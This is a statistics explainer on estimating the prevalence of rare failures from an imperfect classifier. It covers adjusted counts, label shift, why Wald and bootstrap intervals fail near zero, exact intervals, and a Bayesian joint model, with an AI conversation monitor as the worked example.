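# Bayesian quantification and credible intervals for prevalence near zero

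## What is being estimated when failures are rare and the classifier is imperfect?

Quantification is the task of estimating what share of a large unlabelled collection belongs to a given class, whereas classification aims to label each case correctly. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) gives the example of a cheap, inaccurate COVID-19 test that a large part of the population could take every week. The test may not settle whether a particular person has the virus, but epidemiologists could still use the results to estimate how many people do. Similarly, a company that runs an AI system may want to know what share of its users' conversations contain a serious failure. There are too many conversations for people to read, so the company runs an automatic classifier over them and counts how many it flags.

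The *prevalence* is the true share of failures in the target population. A *classifier* is any automatic procedure that flags cases as failures, including medical tests and language models acting as judges. The *flag rate* is the share of cases that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Only the flag rate can be observed directly, and it can differ from the prevalence. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

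The gap between the measured rate and the true prevalence matters most when the condition is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT Responses in Sensitive Conversations* says that conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. Some of those differences come from how a case is defined. Once the definition is fixed, the rest come from the classifier's errors.

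### From the flag rate to the prevalence

Two rates describe how often a classifier errs. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the classifier flags a true failure. The *false positive rate* is the probability that it flags a case that is not a failure. Medical writers usually quote *specificity*, which is one minus the false positive rate. Analysts estimate both rates on a *calibration set*, which consists of cases with trusted labels, usually from people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement for language-model judges, in which a large set of cases has only the judge's verdicts and a smaller set also has human labels.

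The flag rate follows from these quantities in two steps. Failures make up a share of the population equal to the prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. All other cases make up one minus the prevalence, and the classifier flags a fraction of those equal to its false positive rate. Adding the two kinds of flag gives the mixing equation:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

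To solve it for the prevalence, collect the terms on the right into false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate). Then subtract the false positive rate from both sides and divide:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Substituting estimates on the right-hand side gives the *adjusted count*, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) traces it back to at least the 1960s. The denominator is Youden's J. If it is zero, the classifier flags failures and benign cases at the same rate, so the flags carry no information about prevalence.

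Suppose a monitor flags 150 of 100,000 conversations. Its developers have tested it on 200 known failures and 2,000 known benign conversations.

| Cases | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: known failures | 200 | 170 | 85% (estimated sensitivity) |
| Calibration: known benign | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% (estimated false positive rate) |
| Deployment: unlabelled | 100,000 | 150 | 0.15% (flag rate) |

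The adjusted count is (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.85 − 0.001), or about 0.059%. That is 59 failures in 100,000 conversations, compared with 150 from the raw rate. The monitor would catch about 50 of the 59 and miss 9. The other 100 flags would come from the 99,941 benign conversations, so two-thirds of all flags would be false alarms, even though the monitor flags only one benign conversation in a thousand.

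Real classifiers can do much worse than this. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, estimates that roughly 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms if 2% of citations were bad. Even the best tool it covers raises four or five false alarms for each true catch at a prevalence of 1–2%. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of a failure before any flag, multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. That ratio is only about 2 for GPT-5.1, compared with 850 for the monitor above, where such a high ratio is necessary because failures are much rarer.

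False alarms can also distort the raw rate far more than missed failures can. Missed failures can lower it by no more than the prevalence, which is tiny, while false alarms can come from nearly the whole population. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative error of the raw rate as the false positive rate divided by the prevalence, minus a term that stays below one if the classifier beats chance. With both the prevalence and the false positive rate at 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. For the monitor, the formula gives an overstatement of about 155%. The same paper adds that false positives in its setting are rarely innocuous. Expert reviewers mostly find material close to the policy line, so an inflated figure may still track something that users dislike, though not the prevalence of violations.

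Correcting for false alarms can make the estimate negative. The adjusted count's numerator is the flag rate minus the estimated false positive rate, and its denominator is positive for any classifier that does better than chance, so the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the estimated false positive rate. The monitor is close to that point. If it had flagged three of the 2,000 benign calibration cases, the estimate would have been exactly zero, and with four it would have been about −0.059%.

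Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give an example with real patients in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Among 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's validation data included 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. Adjusting for misclassification lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. If a second person among those 32 had tested positive, the estimate would have been about −1%.

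Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, call negative prevalence estimates "meaninglessly negative". That is fair as a description of the estimate, but the sign is still informative. Even a population with no failures would produce flags at the false positive rate, and no possible prevalence would produce a lower flag rate on average. A negative estimate therefore means that either chance has moved one of the estimates or the calibration figures do not apply to this population. Rounding the estimate up to zero does not address the cause, and the usual normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals have related problems.

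### Enriched calibration sets and label shift

Failures make up about 9% of the monitor's calibration set, but their estimated prevalence in the population is 0.059%. Labelling conversations at random would not produce such a set, since 2,200 random conversations would contain about one failure, and finding 200 failures would take roughly 340,000 labels. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder form of the problem for algorithms that search health records for patients with a disease. At 2% prevalence, 500 random patients include about ten with the disease. If the algorithm finds nine of the ten, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be as low as 0.6. Analysts therefore enrich the set by looking for failures, for instance in user complaints or earlier audits, until they have enough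 to measure sensitivity.

After that, the share of failures in the set reflects the analysts' choices and no longer measures how common failures are. The same is true of collections of deliberately hard cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card: Sensitive Conversations* describes evaluations built around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

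Enrichment does not change sensitivity or the false positive rate, because each is measured within a single class. Sensitivity, for example, is the fraction of known failures that are flagged, so adding benign cases does not affect it. Using the two rates in deployment requires one more assumption, *label shift*, under which the share of failures may differ between the two populations but the classifier behaves the same way within each class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates this with a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it reports 5%. More people are ill, but the disease still looks the same on an X-ray. Since the X-ray is the detector's only input, it will flag the same fraction of sick patients and the same fraction of healthy ones as before. Tasche, who uses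 the older name "prior probability shift", proves that under this assumption the adjusted count equals the true prevalence when it is computed from the true flag rate and error rates.

The chance that a flag is correct does not carry over from calibration to deployment. In the monitor's calibration set, 170 of the 172 flagged cases (99%) are failures, but in deployment only about a third are. Some correction methods rely on this chance. One takes the share of failures among flagged and among unflagged calibration cases and applies both to the deployment data. For the monitor, it would give a prevalence of about 1.6%, more than 25 times the adjusted count's estimate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared five estimators in simulations where the calibration and test sets had different class balances, and only the adjusted count remained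 unbiased.

For rare failures, the adjusted count seems a better starting point than prediction-powered inference, even if its variance is larger. Prediction-powered inference adds the classifier's average error on the calibration set back to the flag rate. Chen and colleagues prove that it has a smaller variance than the adjusted count in large samples, but their proof assumes the calibration cases are a random sample of the collection under study. When prevalence is near zero, a random sample of practical size contains almost no failures, and with an enriched set, prediction-powered inference in its basic form is biased.

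Enrichment can bias the estimate of sensitivity if analysts select cases by the classifier's own flags. Bhasin and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers check 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records, and find 49 patients with the disease in the first group and 3 in the second. The uncorrected sensitivity is 49 out of 52, or 0.94. But the flagged sample represents 100 patients and the unflagged sample represents 1,000, so the 49 detected cases scale up to 98 and the 3 missed cases to 60. The corrected sensitivity is 98 out of 158, or 0.62.

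The label shift assumption may also fail. Failures that entered a calibration set because they were blatant may be easier to flag than those in ordinary traffic. A judge can also be better at grading one system than another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) estimated Youden's J for a single judge at 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's.

### Distributions and intervals for a proportion

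The adjusted count is a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty by giving each unknown quantity a probability distribution, called the *prior* before the data come in and the *posterior* afterwards. Suppose an analyst estimates a new classifier's sensitivity by testing it on ten known failures. Her prior is flat, meaning that she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If the classifier flags nine of the ten, her posterior peaks at 0.9, with less than a 1% probability that the sensitivity is below one half.

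The usual distribution for an unknown proportion *p* is the *beta distribution*. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1−*p*)^(*b*−1). The mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*), and Beta(1, 1) is the flat distribution. Its great convenience is the way it absorbs counts. The probability of seeing *x* flagged cases among *n* is proportional to *p*^*x* × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*x*). The posterior is proportional to the prior times this probability, so the exponents simply add:

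Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, *x* flagged out of *n* → Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*) posterior

With a flat prior, catching *x* of *n* failures gives the posterior Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), the form that Ausvet gives in its EpiTools calculators for epidemiologists. Catching nine out of ten gives Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83. The parameters of the prior act like cases the analyst has already seen. If she had started from Beta(8, 2), because similar classifiers tend to catch about 80% of failures, the posterior would have been Beta(17, 3), with a mean of 0.85.

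A *credible interval* is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of Beta(10, 2) leaves the range from 0.59 to 0.98. With the flat prior, and if the ten failures are independent draws, the sensitivity has a 95% probability of lying in that range.

A *confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals are meant to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For nine out of ten, the Wilson interval, a standard choice, runs from about 0.60 to 0.98, almost the same numbers. But the 95% describes how the procedure would perform over many samples of ten failures, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true value. The procedure needs no prior.

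An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. If the true sensitivity is 0.9, the Wilson interval contains it only when the classifier catches at least eight of the ten failures. That happens 93% of the time, so the coverage is 93%, slightly below the nominal 95%. Coverage is an equally good test of credible intervals, and here the flat-prior interval contains 0.9 in exactly the same samples. In harder problems, researchers measure coverage by simulation. Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 datasets at each of 21 true values and found that their interval around the adjusted count contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the raw rate almost never did. Their simulated judge had a false positive rate of 30%, so flags were never scarce, which makes the result weak evidence about a monitor that flags 150 conversations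 in 100,000.

Because the calibration labels are trusted, the beta rule with flat priors gives posteriors of Beta(171, 31) for the monitor's sensitivity and Beta(3, 1999) for its false positive rate. The rule does not work for the prevalence, because the 150 flags are an unknown mixture of failures and false alarms, so there is no count of true failures to add to the prior. Any posterior for the prevalence must use the mixing equation and treat prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate as uncertain at the same time.

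## Why do normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals miss the truth near zero?

Most analysts put error bars on a proportion in one of two ways. The *Wald interval* is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, which assumes the estimate is roughly normally distributed. For the *percentile bootstrap*, the analyst draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate on each, and takes the range of the middle 95%. Near zero, both methods can give intervals that are far too short, even when every label is correct. When a classifier assigns the labels, its errors are a second reason the intervals can miss the true prevalence.

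### No failures in 1,000 cases

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, label each one correctly and find no failures. The estimated standard error of a proportion *p̂* from *n* cases is √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). This is zero when *p̂* = 0, so the normal-approximation (Wald) interval runs from zero to zero. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because resampling conversations that contain no failures never produces a failure.

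If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains one failure on average. The probability that it contains none is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.37, and in those samples neither interval includes the true rate. Both include it when the sample has one to five failures and miss it when there are six or more, which happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. These nominal 95% intervals therefore include the true rate in about 63% of samples.

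Coverage gets worse as the rate falls. Neither interval can contain a positive rate *p* unless the sample has at least one failure, so coverage is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 cases and a rate of one in 100,000, this limit is 1%. If the rate is exactly zero, both intervals always contain it.

Much of the trouble comes from calculating the standard error from the estimate itself. At a true rate of 0.1%, the standard error for 1,000 cases is also 0.1%. An analyst who knew this and saw no failures would report zero plus or minus 0.196%, which covers the truth. The Wald formula uses the estimated rate instead, so a sample that puts the estimate too low also makes the interval too short. The bootstrap has an equivalent weakness because it draws from the sample in place of the population, so if the sample has no failures, no resample will have any.

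The distribution of the count is also lopsided, since it stops at zero and has a long tail on the right. When the expected count is one, a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 16% of its probability below zero. In the example, nearly every interval that misses lies below the true rate, whereas an ideal 95% interval would miss about equally often on each side. Missing low is worse for a safety claim, because the analyst concludes that failures are rarer than they are.

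Because counts are whole numbers, coverage changes abruptly as the sample grows. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example with a true failure rate of 0.5%. The Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at a sample size of 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all samples. Their interval has an upper limit of about 2.96/*n*, which is just above 0.5% at 591 and just below it at 592, so at 592 all of these samples give intervals that miss the true rate. For a true rate of 0.1%, the same drop comes at a sample size of 2,960.

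Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected number of failures is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that neither threshold is safe. In large samples, the worst-case coverage is at most 87.5% for a threshold of 5 and at most 92.6% for a threshold of 10. Analysts also can't check whether the condition holds, because it depends on the unknown rate.

### What the theorems say

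Wang (2013), in *A note on bootstrap confidence intervals for proportions*, proved that any percentile bootstrap interval for a proportion has a worst-case coverage of zero over all possible rates, whatever the sample size and nominal level. This follows from the bound above, because for any fixed *n*, some positive rates are so small that almost every sample contains no failures and almost every interval is the single point zero. The Wald interval has the same property. This worst-case result does not rule out the bootstrap for a rate of 30%, but it means that no sample size makes the bootstrap safe for every small rate.

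Bootstrap intervals can miss the truth near zero even when they resample from a smoothed estimate that is never zero. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2019), in *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size*, examined a version that adds roughly two failures and two non-failures to the data for a 95% interval, and its worst-case coverage is still zero. Every resampled estimate includes the added failures, so with 1,000 cases the interval never reaches below about 0.19% and always misses a true rate of 0.1%. Raising the confidence level can lower coverage, because the method then adds more failures and non-failures. With ten cases and 100 resamples, average coverage across all possible rates was 67% for a nominal 80% interval and 56% for a nominal 99% interval.

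In *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (2000), Andrews showed that the bootstrap can fail when a parameter's true value lies at the edge of its permitted range. The bootstrap distribution of the estimate then does not approach the estimate's real sampling distribution, even as the sample grows without limit. His example, first published in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (1997), uses normal observations with variance one and a mean that cannot be negative. The estimate is the sample mean, or zero if the sample mean is negative.

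If the true mean is zero, this estimate equals zero in half of all samples. But when a sample's mean is one standard error above zero, its bootstrap samples scatter around that value, and only 16% of them give an estimate of zero. More data do not close this gap, because the sample mean still typically lies about one standard error from the boundary, even as the standard error shrinks.

Andrews found that when the true mean is exactly zero, two kinds of percentile interval contain it more often than their nominal level. Wang, Marriott and Li (2017), in *Asymptotic coverage probabilities of bootstrap percentile confidence intervals for constrained parameters*, calculated the exact coverage of one such interval. At a nominal 95%, it is 97.5% if the true mean is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and 95% beyond that. The upper limit is always at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, even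 when the estimate is zero, so the interval can miss a true mean smaller than that only by lying entirely above it.

Unlike the variance in Andrews's example, which is fixed at one, the variance of a proportion approaches zero as the rate does, and the estimated variance is zero whenever the count is zero. His theorem is sometimes a reason to distrust the bootstrap near a boundary, but it does not explain the 63% coverage above, which occurs at small positive rates. At a rate of exactly zero, the bootstrap interval for a proportion contains the true value more often than its nominal level, as Andrews's interval does.

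### Intervals that survive a zero count

When labels are perfect, the standard fixes use *test inversion*. The analyst tests each candidate rate and keeps those that would not make the observed count surprising. Each test calculates the spread of possible counts from the candidate rate instead of the estimate, so a count of zero no longer implies zero uncertainty.

The Wilson interval, which the previous section used for a classifier's sensitivity, does this with a normal approximation. At a candidate rate of 0.1% and 1,000 cases, the expected count is 1 and its standard deviation is also about 1. A count of zero is one standard deviation away, so 0.1% stays in the interval. The limits are

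(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± (*z*√*n*/(*n* + *z*²)) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) + *z*²/(4*n*))

where *x* is the count and *z* is 1.96 for 95%. With no failures they reduce to zero and *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 0.38% for 1,000 cases. The approximation still has a weak spot very close to zero. Brown and colleagues report that for large samples the coverage dips to 83.8% when the expected count is about 0.18, which for 1,000 cases means a rate of 0.018%. Just below that rate, a single failure is enough to lift the whole interval above the truth.

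The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It includes every rate for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both at least 2.5%. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it can be well above. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend other intervals unless the guarantee is essential. That objection is weaker for rare failures, because with a count of zero the Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly shorter than Wilson's, and its coverage does not dip near zero.

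An analyst who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 5% error on one side. After zero failures in *n* cases, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which the probability of seeing no failures is 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the *rule of three*. For 1,000 cases with no failures, the bound is 0.3%.

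| Method, 1,000 correctly labelled cases | Interval after zero failures | Coverage if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | 63% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0 | 63% |
| Wilson | 0 to 0.38% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 0.37% | 98% |
| Exact one-sided bound (rule of three) | 0 to 0.30% | 100% |

Chang (2026) makes the general point in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that a run of clean cases can support the claim that a rate is below some threshold, but never that it is zero. Claiming a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 consecutive clean cases, assuming the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. An analyst who checks the bound after each batch and stops when it is low enough needs a *confidence sequence*, a wider interval that stays valid whatever the stopping rule.

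### The variance of the adjusted count

With an imperfect classifier, the estimate depends on three proportions, each with its own sampling error. Write *r* for the flag rate among *D* deployment cases, *s* for the sensitivity measured on *M* known failures, and *f* for the false positive rate measured on *N* known benign cases. Let π be the prevalence and *J* = *s* − *f*. The usual normal-approximation interval comes from the *delta method*, which treats the adjusted count as a straight-line function of the three rates for small errors. A small increase in the flag rate raises the estimate by 1/*J* times as much. Increases in sensitivity and the false positive rate lower it by π/*J* and (1 − π)/*J* times as much. Squaring these multipliers and applying them to the three sampling variances gives

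variance ≈ [*r*(1 − *r*)/*D* + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*M* + (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*N*] / *J*²

This is algebraically the same as the formula that Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) give in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*. At low prevalence the terms are very unequal. For the previous section's monitor, which flagged 2 of its 2,000 benign calibration cases, the values are:

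| Source of error | Term | Value for the monitor | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | *r*(1 − *r*)/*D* | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity | π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*M* | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.04% |
| False positive rate | (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 97% |

Uncertainty about the false positive rate carries over almost in full to the prevalence estimate, because nearly every conversation is benign, while uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters, because its term contains the square of a tiny prevalence. Even running the monitor on an unlimited number of conversations would shorten the interval by only 1.5%.

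The standard error is 0.084%, so the Wald interval around the estimate of 0.059% runs from −0.107% to 0.224%. The lower end is impossible because prevalence cannot be negative. The upper end is implausible because a prevalence of 0.224% would produce about 190 flags from true failures alone, and only 150 flags were observed. The normal approximation makes the interval symmetric even though most of the error in the estimate comes from a count of only two false alarms.

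The number of false alarms in the calibration set can also be zero. If the monitor's true false positive rate is 0.1%, there is a 14% chance that 2,000 benign calibration cases produce no false alarms. The estimated variance then loses its largest term, and the interval shrinks to between 0.146% and 0.207%, less than a fifth of its previous width. If the true prevalence is 0.059%, the whole interval lies above it. The bootstrap fails in the same samples, because resampling 2,000 unflagged cases never produces a flag. If the monitor's estimated rates are the true ones, the Wald interval covers the prevalence about 86% of the time.

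The collapse in the first example, where a count of zero failures made the system look too safe, can also happen in the calibration set, with the opposite effect. If the calibration set contains no false alarms, every flag looks like a real failure, so the estimate comes out too high.

### Simulated coverage with an imperfect test

Cai and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulations modelled on an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. Each simulated survey tested 3,330 people with a test of 83% sensitivity and used 157 known positives to estimate that sensitivity. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at a true prevalence of 1.2%. Negative controls, who are people known not to have had the disease, correspond to a monitor's benign calibration cases.

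| Negative controls | True specificity | Delta method | Bootstrap | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | 97.0% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| 371 | 99.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 97.6% |
| 371 | 99.6% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 98.2% |
| 371 | 100% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| 3,324 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| 3,324 | 99.0% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| 3,324 | 99.6% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| 3,324 | 100% | 94.8% | 94.2% | 93.2% |

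With 371 controls, the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals did worst with a very good test rather than the poorest one. At 97% specificity, the controls contain about 11 false positives, enough for a normal approximation to work tolerably. At 99.6%, they contain 1.5 on average, and 23% of control samples have none. In those samples, the adjusted count estimate averages about 1.7%, and the interval often lies entirely above the true prevalence of 1.2%. A perfect test avoids the problem because its false positive rate really is zero. With 3,324 controls, all three methods perform similarly, since even a 99.6% specific test produces about 13 false positives.

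Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated surveys and has a standard error of up to about one percentage point. The small differences between the delta method and the bootstrap could easily be chance, but the shortfall at 99.6% specificity is much too large for that. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, found almost the same result with 401 controls and 100,000 simulated surveys. Coverage was 90.4% for the delta method and 89.5% for both the percentile bootstrap and a more elaborate bootstrap that adjusts for bias and for changes in the standard error. Coverage fell sharply when they reduced the number of negative controls.

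The simulations test the standard methods under easier conditions than monitoring for rare failures would. The simulated prevalence of 1.2% is about 20 times the prevalence in the monitoring case, and three times the false positive rate of a test with 99.6% specificity. In the monitoring case, the false positive rate exceeds the prevalence, so an error in that rate causes a larger relative error in the prevalence estimate.

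### Exact intervals with unknown error rates

Test inversion is harder with an imperfect classifier. A candidate prevalence does not determine how many flags to expect, since that also depends on the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Cai and colleagues deal with this by searching over the possibilities:

1. They calculate 99.9% intervals for the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.
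2. For each candidate prevalence, they lay a fine grid over the combinations of the three rates that lie within these intervals and imply that prevalence.
3. At each grid point they simulate new datasets and record how often the estimate falls at least as far from the candidate, in standard errors, as the real estimate did.
4. They keep the candidate if this share is at least 4.7% at any grid point.

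The threshold is 4.7% instead of 5% because there is up to a 0.3% chance that one of the three initial intervals is wrong. Taking the most favourable grid point protects the coverage whatever the true error rates are.

The exact intervals are wider than the delta-method intervals and take more computation. At 99.6% specificity with 371 controls, they averaged 1.9 percentage points in length, compared with 1.7 for the delta method. That seems a small increase for raising coverage from 88.6% to 98.2%. With a perfect test, they were 1.5 points long, compared with 0.8 for the delta intervals, which already had about the right coverage. Computing one exact interval took half a minute on a desktop computer. The coverage guarantee also doesn't account for errors from the simulation and the grid, which may explain why the exact intervals contained the true value only 93.2% of the time in one setting.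 DiCiccio and colleagues remove the grid error by bounding the result over each whole grid cell, so their version is also valid between grid points.

The paper also tested approximations that need less computation. For each candidate prevalence, these avoid the search by using only the sensitivity and false positive rate that best fit the data. Coverage ranged from 92.7% to 96.3%, depending on the test statistic, and the average length stayed within about 4% of the delta method's. Coverage near 95% therefore didn't require much longer intervals. The delta method's intervals were mostly in the wrong place, or too short in samples that needed longer ones.

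A cruder exact method, *projection*, calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for each of the three rates and reports the lowest and highest prevalence that any combination allows. It assumes that all three estimates could be wrong in the worst direction at once. In the same simulations, its intervals contained the true prevalence essentially every time and were 46% longer than the delta method's.

*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) describes an intermediate method called *melding*. It uses the two beta distributions whose percentiles form the ends of a Clopper-Pearson interval. For *x* flags in *n* cases, these are Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1) for the lower end and Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*) for the upper. To find the upper limit for the prevalence, the method draws the flag rate from its upper distribution and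 both error rates from their lower ones, calculates the adjusted count for each set of draws, and takes the 97.5th percentile. The lower limit reverses the choices and takes the 2.5th percentile. For the monitor, this gives an interval from zero to about 0.17%. The upper limit is below the Wald interval's 0.224% because the false positive rate cannot fall below zero, so no more than about 150 flags can be real.

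Melding has no general proof of coverage. In simulated surveys of 100 people, with 60 positive controls and 300 negative controls, the melded interval lay entirely above the true prevalence less than 2.5% of the time. Intervals from an older approximate method generally did so more than 2.5% of the time. Lying entirely above the true prevalence is the relevant error for a classifier whose calibration set may contain no false alarms.

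### Samples with unequal weights

Some samples over-represent part of the population, and analysts correct for this by giving each case a weight. A company might sample new users at ten times the rate of established ones, then count each conversation with an established user ten times. A few heavily weighted cases can dominate such an estimate, so 1,000 weighted cases may carry no more information than a few hundred equally weighted ones.

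Cai and colleagues repeated their simulation with individual weights from the real survey. The bootstrap's coverage was 86.2% at 97% specificity, 70.5% at 99.6% and 49.9% at 100%. The delta method's coverage also fell, to 78.0% at 100% specificity. Their own method, which is no longer exact for weighted data, had 86.0% coverage at that specificity.

The 49.9% figure probably overstates the case against bootstrapping in general. In that setting the bootstrap intervals averaged 0.8 percentage points in length, the same as without weights, while the delta intervals averaged 2.0. The bootstrap intervals also stayed the same length in a separate simulation with weighted strata, so the resampling seems to have left out the extra variance from the weights. A bootstrap that resampled people together with their weights should do better, though it still could not produce a heavily weighted failure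 that the sample had missed.

The Wilson interval also has a weighted version, which *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* obtains by replacing the number of cases in the formula with an effective sample size. That size is hard to estimate when failures are rare. A common estimate uses the weights of the observed failures, so if none of the heavily weighted cases happens to be a failure, the sample looks more informative than it is.

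Bayer and colleagues simulated this problem with perfect tests. Two established methods based on an effective sample size fell below 60% coverage when the prevalence was 0.5%, the weights were extremely uneven and the failures were concentrated among the heaviest weights. Their alternative sets its upper limit by assuming that one more failure might exist and might carry the largest weight in the sample. It kept at least 95% coverage in every setting they tried, but it was often two or three times as wide as the established intervals, with coverage near 100%. When they added an imperfect test, some intervals were 12 percentage points wide even though the prevalence was low. Intervals that wide may accurately reflect a small and uneven sample, but they cannot show whether failures are rare.

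### Clipping negative estimates to zero

Analysts often replace a negative prevalence estimate or interval limit with zero. Clipping an interval's lower limit in this way is harmless but does not improve coverage, because the true prevalence cannot be negative. The monitor's Wald interval, for example, has the same coverage when it is clipped to run from zero to 0.224%. The misses come from intervals that lie in the wrong place above zero, and clipping does not move them.

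Clipping an interval at zero is misleading when the whole interval is negative. If the monitor had flagged nine of its 2,000 benign calibration cases, its adjusted-count estimate would have been about −0.35%, and the upper Wald limit would have been just below zero. Clipping both limits would leave an interval containing only zero, which looks like certainty that no failures exist. It is more likely that the calibration figures do not apply to the deployed traffic.

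Clipping negative estimates to zero also biases averages upward. Unclipped estimates err in both directions, so their errors roughly cancel over many independent estimates. If the true prevalence is zero and the errors are normal, clipped estimates average 0.4 standard errors above zero. For the monitor that would be 0.034%, more than half of its estimated prevalence. A team combining estimates from several periods should therefore keep the negative ones until after averaging.

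Cai and colleagues mention a transformation that avoids negative limits. It calculates the delta interval for the log odds, log(π/(1 − π)), and converts the limits back. The resulting interval always stays between zero and one, but it never includes zero, and it can't be calculated when the estimate is zero or negative. For the monitor, it runs from 0.0035% to 0.97%. The upper limit implies more than 800 flags from true failures alone, but the monitor raised only 150 in total.

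## How does a Bayesian model estimate the prevalence and the classifier's error rates together?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a joint prior distribution over the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. It then weights each combination of the three by how probable the observed flags in deployment and in the calibration set would be if those values were true.

### The joint model

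As before, π is the prevalence, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the flag rate. Suppose the classifier flags *x* of *D* deployment cases, *u* of *M* known failures and *v* of *N* known benign cases. If the cases are independent draws, each count has a binomial distribution:

*x* ~ Binomial(*D*, *r*), where *r* = π*s* + (1 − π)*f*

*u* ~ Binomial(*M*, *s*)

*v* ~ Binomial(*N*, *f*)

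The first line contains the mixing equation. The same *s* and *f* appear there and in the two calibration lines, which is how the model builds in label shift. Multiplying the three binomial probabilities by the prior gives the joint posterior, up to a constant. With uniform priors the posterior density for the monitor is proportional to

*r*^150 (1 − *r*)^99,850 × *s*^170 (1 − *s*)^30 × *f*^2 (1 − *f*)^1,998

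Adding this up over all values of *s* and *f* gives a posterior for the prevalence alone. Gelman and Carpenter fit the same model with uniform priors, which they describe as placeholders for better information. The calculations below also use uniform priors, although the choice of prior can matter a great deal when there are few failures.

This model's posterior mean and the ends of its credible intervals always lie between 0 and 1. The prior gives zero probability to any prevalence outside that range, and multiplying zero by the probability of the data still gives zero. By contrast, the adjusted count can be negative or greater than 1. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated about a million datasets with prevalences spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the adjusted count fell outside that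 range in 4% of them.

### The monitor's posterior

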